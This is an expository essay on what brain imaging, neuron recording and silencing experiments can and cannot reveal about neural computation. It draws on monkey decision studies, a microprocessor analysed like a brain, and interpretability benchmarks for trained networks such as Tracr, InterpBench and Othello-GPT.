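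A failed decode is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. If someone thinks a region is as likely to encode identity as not, and that a scan would miss the information half the time if it were there, a failure should lower her estimate only from 50 per cent to about 33. A scan can miss information because the neurons are scattered, because the brain uses a format that a linear classifier can't read, or because the information is in the timing of impulses, which is lost when the blood signal adds them together. Guest and Love give the example of neurons that signal a stronger stimulus by firing in more irregular bursts, but no more often overall.

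*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that brain scans of people could distinguish between two famous faces, using a scanning sequence chosen to improve the signal from the front of the temporal lobe. This doesn't contradict the earlier failure in macaques, because the species and the faces were different, but it does show that the macaque result is too narrow to support the general conclusion that fMRI can't decode identity.

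### How imaging can test a theory

Marius Peelen and Paul Downing answered Coltheart's challenge in 2023 with *Testing cognitive theories with multivariate pattern analysis of neuroimaging data*. They reviewed decoding studies of perception, attention, memory, navigation and other abilities, and argued that these had tested theories about how the mind works as well as where in the brain it happens. Decoding helps because researchers can use it to test predictions about particular items. For example, a theory may imply that remembering a picture should produce a pattern of activity similar to that of seeing it, which researchers could not check by averaging the activity over a region.

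In a 2009 experiment by Harrison and Tong, people saw two striped patterns with different tilts and then had to remember one of them. While they looked at a blank screen during the delay, a classifier could identify the remembered tilt from activity in their early visual areas with over 80 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 50. The activity resembled the response to patterns that people saw without paying attention to them. This counts against the theory that people keep only a verbal note, such as "tilted left", because a verbal note gives no reason to expect activity in visual areas that depends on the tilt.

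Anderson accepted in 1978 that physiological data might decide between pictures and propositions, and this experiment provides some of the data he lacked. It doesn't settle the question, because people might keep both the visual pattern and a verbal note, and answer from the note. Still, one theory predicted the result and another did not, which is what Coltheart asked for. I think Peelen and Downing are right that his verdict now has exceptions.

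Comparing several explicit models usually tells us more than decoding does. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, scanned people looking at 24 computer-generated faces and tested how well different models predicted the similarities among the brain patterns. One model measured each face by how far it departs from an average face, with responses that increase along each direction of departure. In the fusiform face area, it predicted the similarities better than a model whose units respond most to particular faces. But a model that only filters the image for edges of different sizes and orientations, with no account of faces, did about as well. The scans therefore provided evidence against one theory but could not distinguish between two very different ones.

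Guest and Love ask what must be true of the brain for fMRI to work. In fMRI studies, researchers find that the activity pattern for a cat resembles the pattern for a dog more than the pattern for a truck. For fMRI to recover such relations, similar things must produce similar activity, which Guest and Love call functional smoothness, and the differences must remain after activity is averaged within each voxel.

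Some codes lack this property. Suppose each object has three features *A*, *B* and *C*, each either 1 or −1, and the brain stores eight numbers: a constant 1, the three features, and the products *AB*, *AC*, *BC* and *ABC*. Two objects that differ only in *A* then have these codes:

> (1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1)
>
> (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1)

Multiplying the two codes position by position and adding the products gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the codes are uncorrelated. Any two different objects give the same result, whether they differ in one feature or in all three. A brain region that used this code would hold full information about every object, but its response to a cat would differ as much from its response to a dog as from its response to a truck. Hash functions, which computers use to turn each input into an arbitrary-looking label, have much the same effect.

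So the success of imaging makes codes of this sort unlikely in the regions where it succeeds. This narrows down the neural code only modestly, because many codes are smooth. Guest and Love also accept that the brain may use precise timing, as long as it doesn't rely on timing alone. The conclusion doesn't cover regions where imaging fails. Guest and Love found that artificial networks with many layers become less smooth in the later ones, and wondered whether this might explain why some parts of the brain are harder to image.

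### Whether decoders still find only broad categories

Decoders can now recover more than broad categories. Harrison and Tong distinguished two tilts of the same striped pattern, Horikawa's descriptions could pick out one video from 100, and the language decoders recovered the fact that someone couldn't yet drive. Harrison and Tong's classifier still chose between two answers fixed in advance, much as Haxby's method chose among set categories, but Horikawa's system and the language decoders didn't need a preset list of answers.

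The output makes the decoded content look more precise than it is. The woman in the story wanted to be a vet, so the precision of "art history" and "computer science" must have come from the language model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warned in 2019 that a decoder restricted to natural-looking output will add plausible detail of its own, so a convincing reconstruction does not show that all its detail was in the brain. One way to check is to compare the result with what the language model produces without the right brain data. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a system that works from electrical recordings, is designed to account for this problem. It decodes a few keywords, lets a language model build a sentence around them, and uses control conditions to test for information that the language model could not have supplied. This seems more honest than presenting the whole sentence as read from the brain.

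Knowledge of how the brain computes has grown much less. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computation and usually runs in the wrong direction, from activity back to the stimulus, whereas the brain works from the stimulus towards a response. Even if a future decoder transcribed every word a person heard without a mistake, psychologists could still disagree about whether listeners work out a sentence's grammar before its meaning or both together, because the words could be decoded in either case.

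The sealed box with two switches is a simple example of this gap. The number of switches that are on equals the remainder, so a linear classifier could read the remainder perfectly from the switches. It would do just as well if the light ignored the switches and took its signal from some other part. And because the classifier looks at one moment at a time, its perfect score would not show how pressing a button changes the switches, which is the step that makes the box count.

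## Neurons that follow a monkey's decision

Electrodes let researchers follow a single neuron millisecond by millisecond, which a brain scanner can't do. In animals, researchers can also silence the neurons they have recorded from, to test whether activity that correlates with behaviour helps cause it. Neuroscientists have used both methods for decades to study a simple decision, in which a monkey judges whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right.

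### Adding up noisy evidence

The monkey keeps its eyes on a spot in the middle of a screen while a patch of dots flickers nearby. Every few frames the computer redraws each dot, either a step further in the direction of motion or at a random place. The probability that a dot takes the step is called the coherence. At 51.2 per cent the direction is obvious, at 3.2 per cent it is hard to see, and at 0 per cent every dot is placed at random. The monkey answers by looking at one of two targets, and a correct answer earns a drink.

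If the monkey may answer as soon as it is ready, weaker motion makes it both slower and less accurate. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which the animal keeps a running total *x* of the evidence, with evidence for "right" counting as positive and evidence for "left" as negative. In each short interval Δ*t*, the total changes like this:

> *x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *kC*Δ*t* + *ε*√Δ*t*

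Here *C* is the coherence, which is positive for rightward motion, and *ε* is a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total starts at 0. The monkey chooses right when *x* reaches a bound *B*, and left when it reaches −*B*. The parameter *k* sets how fast a given coherence pushes the total along, so it measures the animal's sensitivity to motion. *B* sets how much evidence the animal requires. A third parameter, *t*₀, covers the time that goes on everything except deciding, such as moving the eyes. For rightward motion, the model then predicts:

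> proportion correct = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*kCB*))
>
> mean reaction time = (*B* / *kC*) tanh(*kCB*) + *t*₀

With the invented but plausible values *k* = 10, *B* = 1 and *t*₀ = 0.35 seconds, the predictions are:

| Coherence | Correct | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 65% | 1.32 s |
| 6.4% | 78% | 1.23 s |
| 12.8% | 93% | 1.02 s |
| 25.6% | 99% | 0.74 s |
| 51.2% | almost 100% | 0.55 s |

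Raising *B* to 1.5 makes the animal more careful. At 6.4 per cent coherence it would be right 87 per cent of the time instead of 78, but the decision itself would take about twice as long. Such models fit real data well enough that researchers use them to measure how drugs affect the brain. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* does this with monkeys' choices and reaction times.

A good fit doesn't show that the monkey must be accumulating evidence, because a monkey that added nothing up could behave in much the same way. It might wait for one brief burst of motion strong enough to pass a threshold and forget the weaker bursts. Strong rightward motion produces such a burst sooner and seldom produces a leftward one, so this monkey would also be faster and more accurate at high coherence. Reaction times and accuracy make accumulation a reasonable guess, and many researchers looked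 to neural recordings to confirm it.

### Cells that seemed to keep the total

Two areas of the monkey's cortex matter most here. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT, the monkey's counterpart of V5) respond to the motion itself. Their firing jumps when the dots start moving and stays high until the dots stop. Each neuron in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fires before eye movements to a particular part of the screen. When one of the two targets is in that part, the neuron's firing rises while the monkey watches the dots if it is about to choose that target, and falls if it is about to choose the other. The firing changes faster when the motion is stronger.

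This looks remarkably like a recording of *x*, and many researchers concluded that MT supplies the evidence and LIP adds it up. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes how LIP recordings informed theories of decisions while those theories informed how researchers interpreted the recordings. That should make us a little cautious, since data support a theory less when researchers have already interpreted them in its terms.

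In 2006, Hanks and colleagues electrically stimulated LIP neurons to test whether their activity influences decisions. The monkeys became slightly more likely to choose the target those neurons represented, and their reaction times changed by about as much as expected if the stimulation had added to the total. But electrical stimulation spreads along nerve fibres to other areas, so the effects may not have arisen in LIP.

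### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area. They mostly used drifting striped patches instead of dots. The motion came in seven 150-millisecond pulses of varying strength, and the monkey had to report the overall direction.

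They first measured how closely each neuron's firing followed the choice. When a monkey sees exactly the same ambiguous stimulus many times, it sometimes answers left and sometimes right. If one trial of each kind is picked at random, the choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in the neuron's preferred choice. It is 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the choice and 1 for a neuron that predicts it perfectly.

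The experimenters silenced an area by injecting muscimol, a drug that shuts down nerve cells within about 2.5 millimetres but spares fibres passing through. They used electrodes beside the needle to confirm that the cells had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Average loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

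Sensitivity here is the slope of the curve that relates choices to motion strength. If a monkey normally gets 90 per cent right at some strength, losing 68.5 per cent of its sensitivity would lower its score to about 67 per cent, and losing 3.7 per cent would lower it to about 89 per cent. So the monkeys could do without the area that had the strong correlation.

Neither half of this result is as odd as it looks. Thousands of MT neurons respond to the same motion, so each can have a very small effect on the choice while together they supply nearly all the evidence. And LIP might receive news of a decision that other areas have made. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns in general that choice probabilities may come from such top-down signals. (The two scores aren't quite comparable either. Katz and colleagues counted MT spikes while the motion was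 on but LIP spikes shortly before the eye movement, by which time the monkey had probably decided.)

The drug did affect behaviour when used in LIP, though not the judgement of motion. In a control task on the same days, the monkeys saw two targets flash and could look at the remembered position of either one. With LIP silenced, they chose the target on the opposite side of the visual field about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The LIP result also comes from enough sessions to be informative, since the reported statistics make an average loss of more than about 10 per cent unlikely.

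Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in rats in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*. They silenced a frontal and a parietal area, both of which carry signals that resemble accumulating evidence. Silencing the frontal area substantially affected the rats' decisions, but silencing the parietal area did not.

### Whether other circuits took over

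LIP may normally add up the evidence, with other areas compensating when it is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this compensation. If LIP in the other hemisphere was compensating, it should have been less able to do so when both targets were on the affected side, but the monkeys still performed normally. Their performance also did not start badly and then recover, either within sessions or over the study.

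Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find a recovery in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They first mapped the extent of the relevant neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced that whole region in one hemisphere. They used muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, a receptor that silences neurons when the animal receives a drug. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

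In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In pooled data from the sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly on only about 60 per cent of trials when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the 500th, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Recovery was specific to the task, as two of the monkeys still tended to ignore a treat held out on the affected side at the end of the experiment.

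A typical session in the earlier study had about 400 trials, so averaging over it would have hidden part of a fading bias, but a bias that shrank steadily to zero would still average half its initial size. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much cortex, which they suggest may also help explain the difference. They also suspect that the striped patches were so easy to see that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence. Katz and colleagues had also tried ordinary dots and found no effect, but they used them in only two sessions.

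The later study makes it likely that LIP influences these choices in a normal brain, but it can't show whether LIP keeps the running total. The consistent effect was a bias towards one side, while the effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. In the drift-diffusion model, moving the starting point produces a bias. If *x* starts at −0.2*B* and there is no net motion, it reaches the right bound first 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, even though the model still adds evidence perfectly. The study compares the effect to a change in how likely or how valuable each answer is. It also points out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere carries evidence about both directions, so a one-sided loss might produce a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence.

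It does show why a null result from silencing is ambiguous. If the sealed box from earlier contained two counters, either of which could work the light, removing either one alone would change nothing. An investigator who tested them separately might conclude that neither of them counts. A null result can also mean that the drug reached too few cells, or that the test came after the brain had adjusted. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment with MT in which monkeys began to compensate within a single trial. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes scans of monkeys after LIP silencing. On trials when the monkeys still chose the affected side, several areas in both hemispheres became more active, perhaps to make up for the loss.

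Positive results can also mislead, because an injury elsewhere may silence a region by depriving it of input. An experiment is more informative if it tests a prediction about which part of the computation should change. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, the experimenters silenced one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. They expected it to detect when the total reaches the bound, so silencing it should have the same effect as raising the bound for one of the two choices. In their fitted model, that bound rose by 31.9 per cent. A drug that only made the monkeys sleepy would have been unlikely to change just one bound.

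### Correlations between unrelated signals

LIP's correlation with choice is real, whatever it means. Other reported correlates may be products of the statistics. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined neurons in the striatum that supposedly track how rewarding an action has been. In the standard theory, an animal that chooses repeatedly between two actions keeps a value *Q* for each of them. After taking an action and receiving a reward *R* (1 or 0), it updates that action's value:

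> new *Q* = old *Q* + *α*(*R* − old *Q*)

If *Q* is 0.5 and the learning rate *α* is 0.1, a reward raises the value to 0.55 and a failure lowers it to 0.45. Researchers estimate *Q* from an animal's choices and check whether each neuron's firing follows it. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. Studies had reported that 12 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons meet this criterion, depending on the significance threshold.

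Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein ran the same kind of test on neurons that could not have been related to the values, pairing recordings from other experiments with values from a simulated learner.

| Neurons tested | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons whose firing drifts at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
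| Basal ganglia of rats doing a different experiment | 43% |

Each neuron had two tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so slightly under 10 per cent of neurons should have passed by chance. Simulated neurons that encoded an action value and simulated neurons that drifted at random both passed 42 per cent of the time.

The test wrongly treats every trial as independent evidence. Values change slowly because learning is gradual, and firing rates also drift over minutes for many reasons. Two slowly changing signals will often rise or fall together for a while, and each such coincidence covers dozens of trials. If successive values of each signal have a correlation of 0.95, then 174 trials, the average length of the simulated sessions, provide about as much evidence about their relationship as 9 independent trials would. The standard test counts a correlation of 0.15 as significant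 at the 5 per cent level, which is right for 174 independent trials, but the threshold should be closer to the 0.67 required for 9.

Longer experiments don't fix this problem. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not lower the error rate, and for random drift the rate should even rise, because the threshold for significance falls as trials are added. A better test compares each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. If the neuron follows the animal's values, its activity should match those from its own session best. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the standard method classified 32 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons. The new test classified only 3.6 per cent that way, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

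The stricter test also misses more true action-value neurons (it found 29 per cent of those in a simulation), so the result doesn't show that the striatum lacks them. In later work, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the striatum does have them, and *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal cells.

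Even a perfect correction for drift would not show which algorithm the animal uses. An animal can learn to prefer the better action without computing any values, by adjusting the probability of choosing it after each reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, with neurons that encoded only this probability, and the test classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. The probability rises with one action's value and falls with the other's, so these neurons should correlate with both. But in noisy data one of the two correlations often misses significance, and the test then classifies the neuron as encoding only the other value. In a later essay, *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, Elber-Dorozko argues that many different computations will correlate with the same brain activity. A light bulb and a radiator both heat up when switched on, but a model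 of a radiator would explain the bulb's heat badly, because the bulb's mechanism is for making light.

### Choice signals across the mouse brain

For most of this history, researchers recorded from areas they already suspected were involved in decisions. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, sampled nearly the whole brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the middle. The probes covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, many of which mixed the signals of several neurons. The main analysis used 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 regions.

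The team took precautions against chance correlations like those in the striatum. To test whether a region encoded the side of the patch, for example, they generated 200 imaginary sessions with the same statistics as the real one and checked how well the recorded activity predicted the side in each. They counted the region as encoding the side only if its activity predicted the real session better than the imaginary ones.

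About 4 per cent of neurons, some 2,500, fired differently before left and right turns in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. This held after the researchers controlled for the side of the patch and for which side had recently been more likely. These neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals came from the last three, with weaker ones across much of the cortex, the focus of most earlier work on decisions. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. The researchers could read the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions. Activity in almost every region differed between rewarded and unrewarded trials, though much of that difference may reflect licking.

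Finding a choice signal in a region is weaker evidence that the region helps to make the decision when many other regions carry one too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a region helps, and that any region that helps will carry a choice signal. If only one in ten uninvolved regions carried such a signal, finding it should raise her estimate to 71 per cent. If eight in ten did, her estimate should rise only to 24 per cent. These numbers are invented, but LIP's reputation grew when researchers had sampled few other areas and could easily have assumed that choice signals were rare in uninvolved regions.

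The timing and strength of choice signals can still help narrow down where a choice originates, since a region whose signal appears late is unlikely to be the origin. In the mice, some of the earliest signals arose almost simultaneously in the thalamus and cortex, so timing didn't identify a single starting point.

Meshulam and colleagues accept that their data can't show what each region contributes. They also conclude that the data rule out models in which only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong, because a few regions could make the choice and send copies of it to all the others, as may happen with LIP. Distinguishing these possibilities takes interventions, and many more of them if regions can compensate for each other. Silencing each of the 201 regions alone would take 201 experiments, but silencing every pair to find regions that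 can stand in for each other would take 20,100.

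## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Nobody knows the right account of how a monkey makes a decision, so nobody can check whether recording and silencing neurons produces it. But the methods can be tried on a machine that people already understand. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio using the methods of his field. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a more complex machine, a processor from the 1970s.

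### The chip and its games

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's home games console used a nearly identical version. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch, in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. The team's simulation of the chip gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run video games.

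Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, which produced over 250 frames per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick, so the chip's three "behaviours" were the games starting up. For analyses that need spikes (nerve impulses), they counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. It keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which each hold one byte (a number from 0 to 255). An adder does sums column by column, as people do on paper. Each column takes two bits and a carry, and produces one bit of the answer and a new carry. A column consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much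 of this account their methods would recover.

The study began with the wiring diagram. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor around three of the registers. One type stores bits, another connects the registers to a shared data line, and two consist mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and these groups differ only in their place in the circuit, though a neuroscientist might have announced them as new cell types. The groups did match real functions in the chip, but someone who had never heard of a register could hardly have worked out those functions from the groups.

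### The Donkey Kong transistor

Next they damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

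If damage to part of a brain abolished one behaviour and spared two others, many researchers would say that the part was specialised for that behaviour. The same reasoning would imply that some of the chip's transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong. The chip's designers can't have included any transistor for that game, because the 6502 went on sale in 1975 and Donkey Kong came out in 1981.

Damaging one transistor in the adder can stop one game while the others still run. Suppose the damage blocks the carry into the top column, which is worth 128. The chip still gets 70 + 30 right, but it gives 22 instead of 150 for 100 + 50. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor does the same job in every program, and the experiment shows only which of the three games happened to depend on it.

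Whether a transistor is labelled as specific to one game also depends on which games the experimenter tries. If Jonas and Kording had tested only two of their three games, an average of about 257 transistors across the possible pairs would have stopped one game but not the other. Adding the third game would have shown that about 133 of these were needed for that game too. Testing more games would probably also reduce the number that stopped only one game, which was 186 with all three.

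The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter may still be necessary. The experiment "damaged" a transistor by forcing it permanently on, which makes no difference if the transistor stays on throughout start-up anyway, even if it is essential. The test also ended at the first frame, so a fault that prevented the player from jumping would have counted as harmless. The experiment shows only that the games can't start with certain transistors stuck on.

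### Recordings that resemble a brain's

The recordings from the undamaged chip looked like recordings from a brain. During Space Invaders, a few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Some responded most at one particular brightness, and a neuroscientist would probably have said that they encode brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that switching and brightness were correlated because both changed as the game moved through its stages.

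They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors over the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that the transistors were independent, but predictions that assumed independence were badly wrong about how many would switch at once. Researchers have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, it arises from very simple interactions, probably helped by the clock that keeps all the parts in step.

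Jonas and Kording also averaged the transistor switching over patches of the chip roughly a millimetre across, to imitate electrodes and scanners that pick up many neurons together. Different patches had different rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportion seen in brains. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, and that the proportion is a sign of a system on the boundary between order and disorder, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of the program it is running.

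Granger causality did somewhat better. This method tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. With five regions, it correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that collects results) and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Without the blueprint, a researcher could not have told which of the influences it found were real.

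Finally, the researchers tried to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six time courses, treating each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of the six. Among 25 known signals in the chip, they found close matches for two phases of the clock and for the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A neuroscientist would have correctly concluded that the population encodes these signals, but would have learned nothing from this about what the chip reads, writes or adds. The researchers also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Nobody studying a brain has a similar list of known signals to compare the time courses with.

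### What the games show from outside

Someone who watched only the screen during these ten-second runs would have learned even less. With no player, each game plays out the same way every time, so a film of the screen would look identical.

Playing the games would reveal more. Suppose two people reach the same position in Space Invaders, one with 100 points and one with 200, and both make the same moves from then on. Their screens will show different scores. The console gets no input from the screen, so it must store the score, and the two consoles must be in different internal states. Pressing the fire button also raises the score only if the shot hits an alien, so what any machine running the game does next must depend on what it has stored, which is conditional branching in a broad sense.

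A game's behaviour doesn't show that the console contains registers or follows instructions. Atari's arcade game Pong had no processor or program, because its designers built the rules into the wiring. The arcade version of Space Invaders ran on an Intel 8080, whose registers and instructions differ from the 6502's. Behaviour also doesn't show where the score is stored, which in the Atari console is a memory chip separate from the processor.

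An investigator could learn far more by treating the processor alone as the sealed box. Its inputs would be the bytes that arrive at its pins, including the instructions. She could tell it to load a number into each of three registers and later output all three. There are 256³, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill the registers, and each leads to different output. By the state-counting argument, any chip that passes this test needs at least that many internal states. She would have nearly discovered the three registers, but not how the chip encodes their contents.

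Jonas and Kording considered running such purpose-written code but kept to the games, partly because neuroscientists can't load a program of their choice into an animal.

### Whether the test was fair

Brains differ from the 6502 in ways that might matter. Evolution produced them, and their neurons have thousands of inputs. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* objects that we don't know whether brains divide into a hierarchy of modules as a chip does. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be careful about generalising, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. The chip should be easier to study in several ways, since it is small and deterministic and they could record every part of it.

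That reply is only partly convincing, because a method suited to large populations of similar neurons could work badly on a chip and still work well on a brain. Tuning to motion was a good guide to the function of area MT, as the silencing experiment confirmed. The chip study shows that tuning can mislead, but not how often it misleads in brains.

The chip's lack of redundancy is a weaker objection. Losing one neuron seldom affects a monkey's behaviour, whereas 44 per cent of the chip's transistors are each needed to start any game. But redundancy makes silencing harder to interpret, as the recovery after silencing LIP showed. In some small animals, losing a single neuron also visibly changes behaviour.

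The choice of behaviour is a more serious problem. Neuro4ML, an online course, suggests recording and manipulating transistors while a player tries to move left, and damaging several at a time. Jonas and Kording agree that damage would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating the same sum. This fits Krakauer and colleagues' advice to start with the components of a behaviour. But to choose addition as the component, one must already suspect that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known about adders, they could have searched for one.

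### Searching for known structure

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same chip and games to study a narrower question, which transistors affect which others. They found the true links by disturbing each transistor and seeing what changed within half a clock cycle, then tried to infer those links from undisturbed recordings. Only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were linked in one typical stretch, so even if a method found 240 of the 300 and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the other pairs, only about one in eight flagged pairs would be a real link.

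The table gives each method's average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs and would be roughly 0.01 for guessing.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained neural network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network was trained on the true links among half of the transistors in Donkey Kong, and these scores are for the other half. It did about as well on the two games that weren't used in training. This is an improvement, but it requires many known links from the same kind of system, which neuroscientists don't have for brains. Researchers would also still have to work out the registers and adders from the list of links.

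Wang and Kording also found that timing matters. Disturbing transistor 452 at one moment in the recording affected many others, while disturbing it at two earlier moments affected few or almost none. Even a perfectly clean intervention on a single part can therefore give different answers depending on when the experimenter intervenes.

Engineers who take chips apart know what kinds of structures to look for, an advantage that Jonas and Kording's methods lacked. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites methods for extracting state machines, registers and functional modules directly from a chip's wiring.

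Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how the same advantage helped a student called Alex. The trading firm had published a hand-built network of about 2,500 linear layers, with all its weights. Alex soon saw that the last two layers checked whether 16 bytes matched a fixed list. He then spent days tracing circuits and cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the programs he used to solve it still failed. He eventually considered what a puzzle designer would build that nobody could simply run backwards, and guessed that it was a hash function. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted his guess, and the outputs matched those of MD5, a common hash function. Once he knew the algorithm, he could search for neurons whose values matched each of its variables.

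He also found that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, which its designers hadn't intended. The hypothesis that it computes MD5 fitted the inputs he tried first but was false for these longer ones. Moore's theorem about finite experiments implies that this can happen. A network that learned from data also has no designer whose intentions one can guess.

### Networks built as test cases

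Researchers now build networks with known workings to test interpretability methods. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. InterpBench, a later collection, contains networks trained to carry out such programs with more natural-looking weights. The method being tested then has to find the circuit, the set of connected parts that does the task.

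Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a network on 25 such cases and tested it on 16 new ones. In the median case, it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it about 95 per cent of the time. By the same measure, plain correlation scored 87 per cent on the chip running Donkey Kong, so the improvement over the chip results is smaller than it sounds. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that what works on compiled networks may not work on ones trained in the ordinary way.

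In an ordinary language model, researchers have no known correct circuit to check a proposed one against. They usually keep the proposed circuit, replace the signals from everything outside it, and score how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two circuits of equal size can get the better score. They compared circuits that four standard search methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well scored better. In one InterpBench network, when zeros replaced the outside signals, the worse circuit scored better in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and altered versions of it.

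The replacement signals seem to be part of the cause, because they change the inputs to the circuit's own parts. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases of misranking, 96 of the rankings reversed. But their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replacing signals, so it isn't fully independent.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. In the main processing step of each layer, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time, and the output is the sum of one known vector for each active neuron. Because these vectors are known, the researchers could test how well two popular methods for splitting a layer's activity into meaningful parts recover them. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the output from a few learned vectors, using only the output itself. A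 transcoder also uses a few learned vectors, but it predicts the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's vectors were closer to the true ones, with an average similarity of 0.709 against 0.465 for the autoencoder's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

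## A network trained on the moves of a board game

Researchers can't easily check what an ordinary language model has learned about the world from text, because nobody can describe the world completely. A board game makes this much easier, because its whole world is a board and a few rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board inside it. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this network, Othello-GPT, has a model of the board or only a large collection of useful rules.

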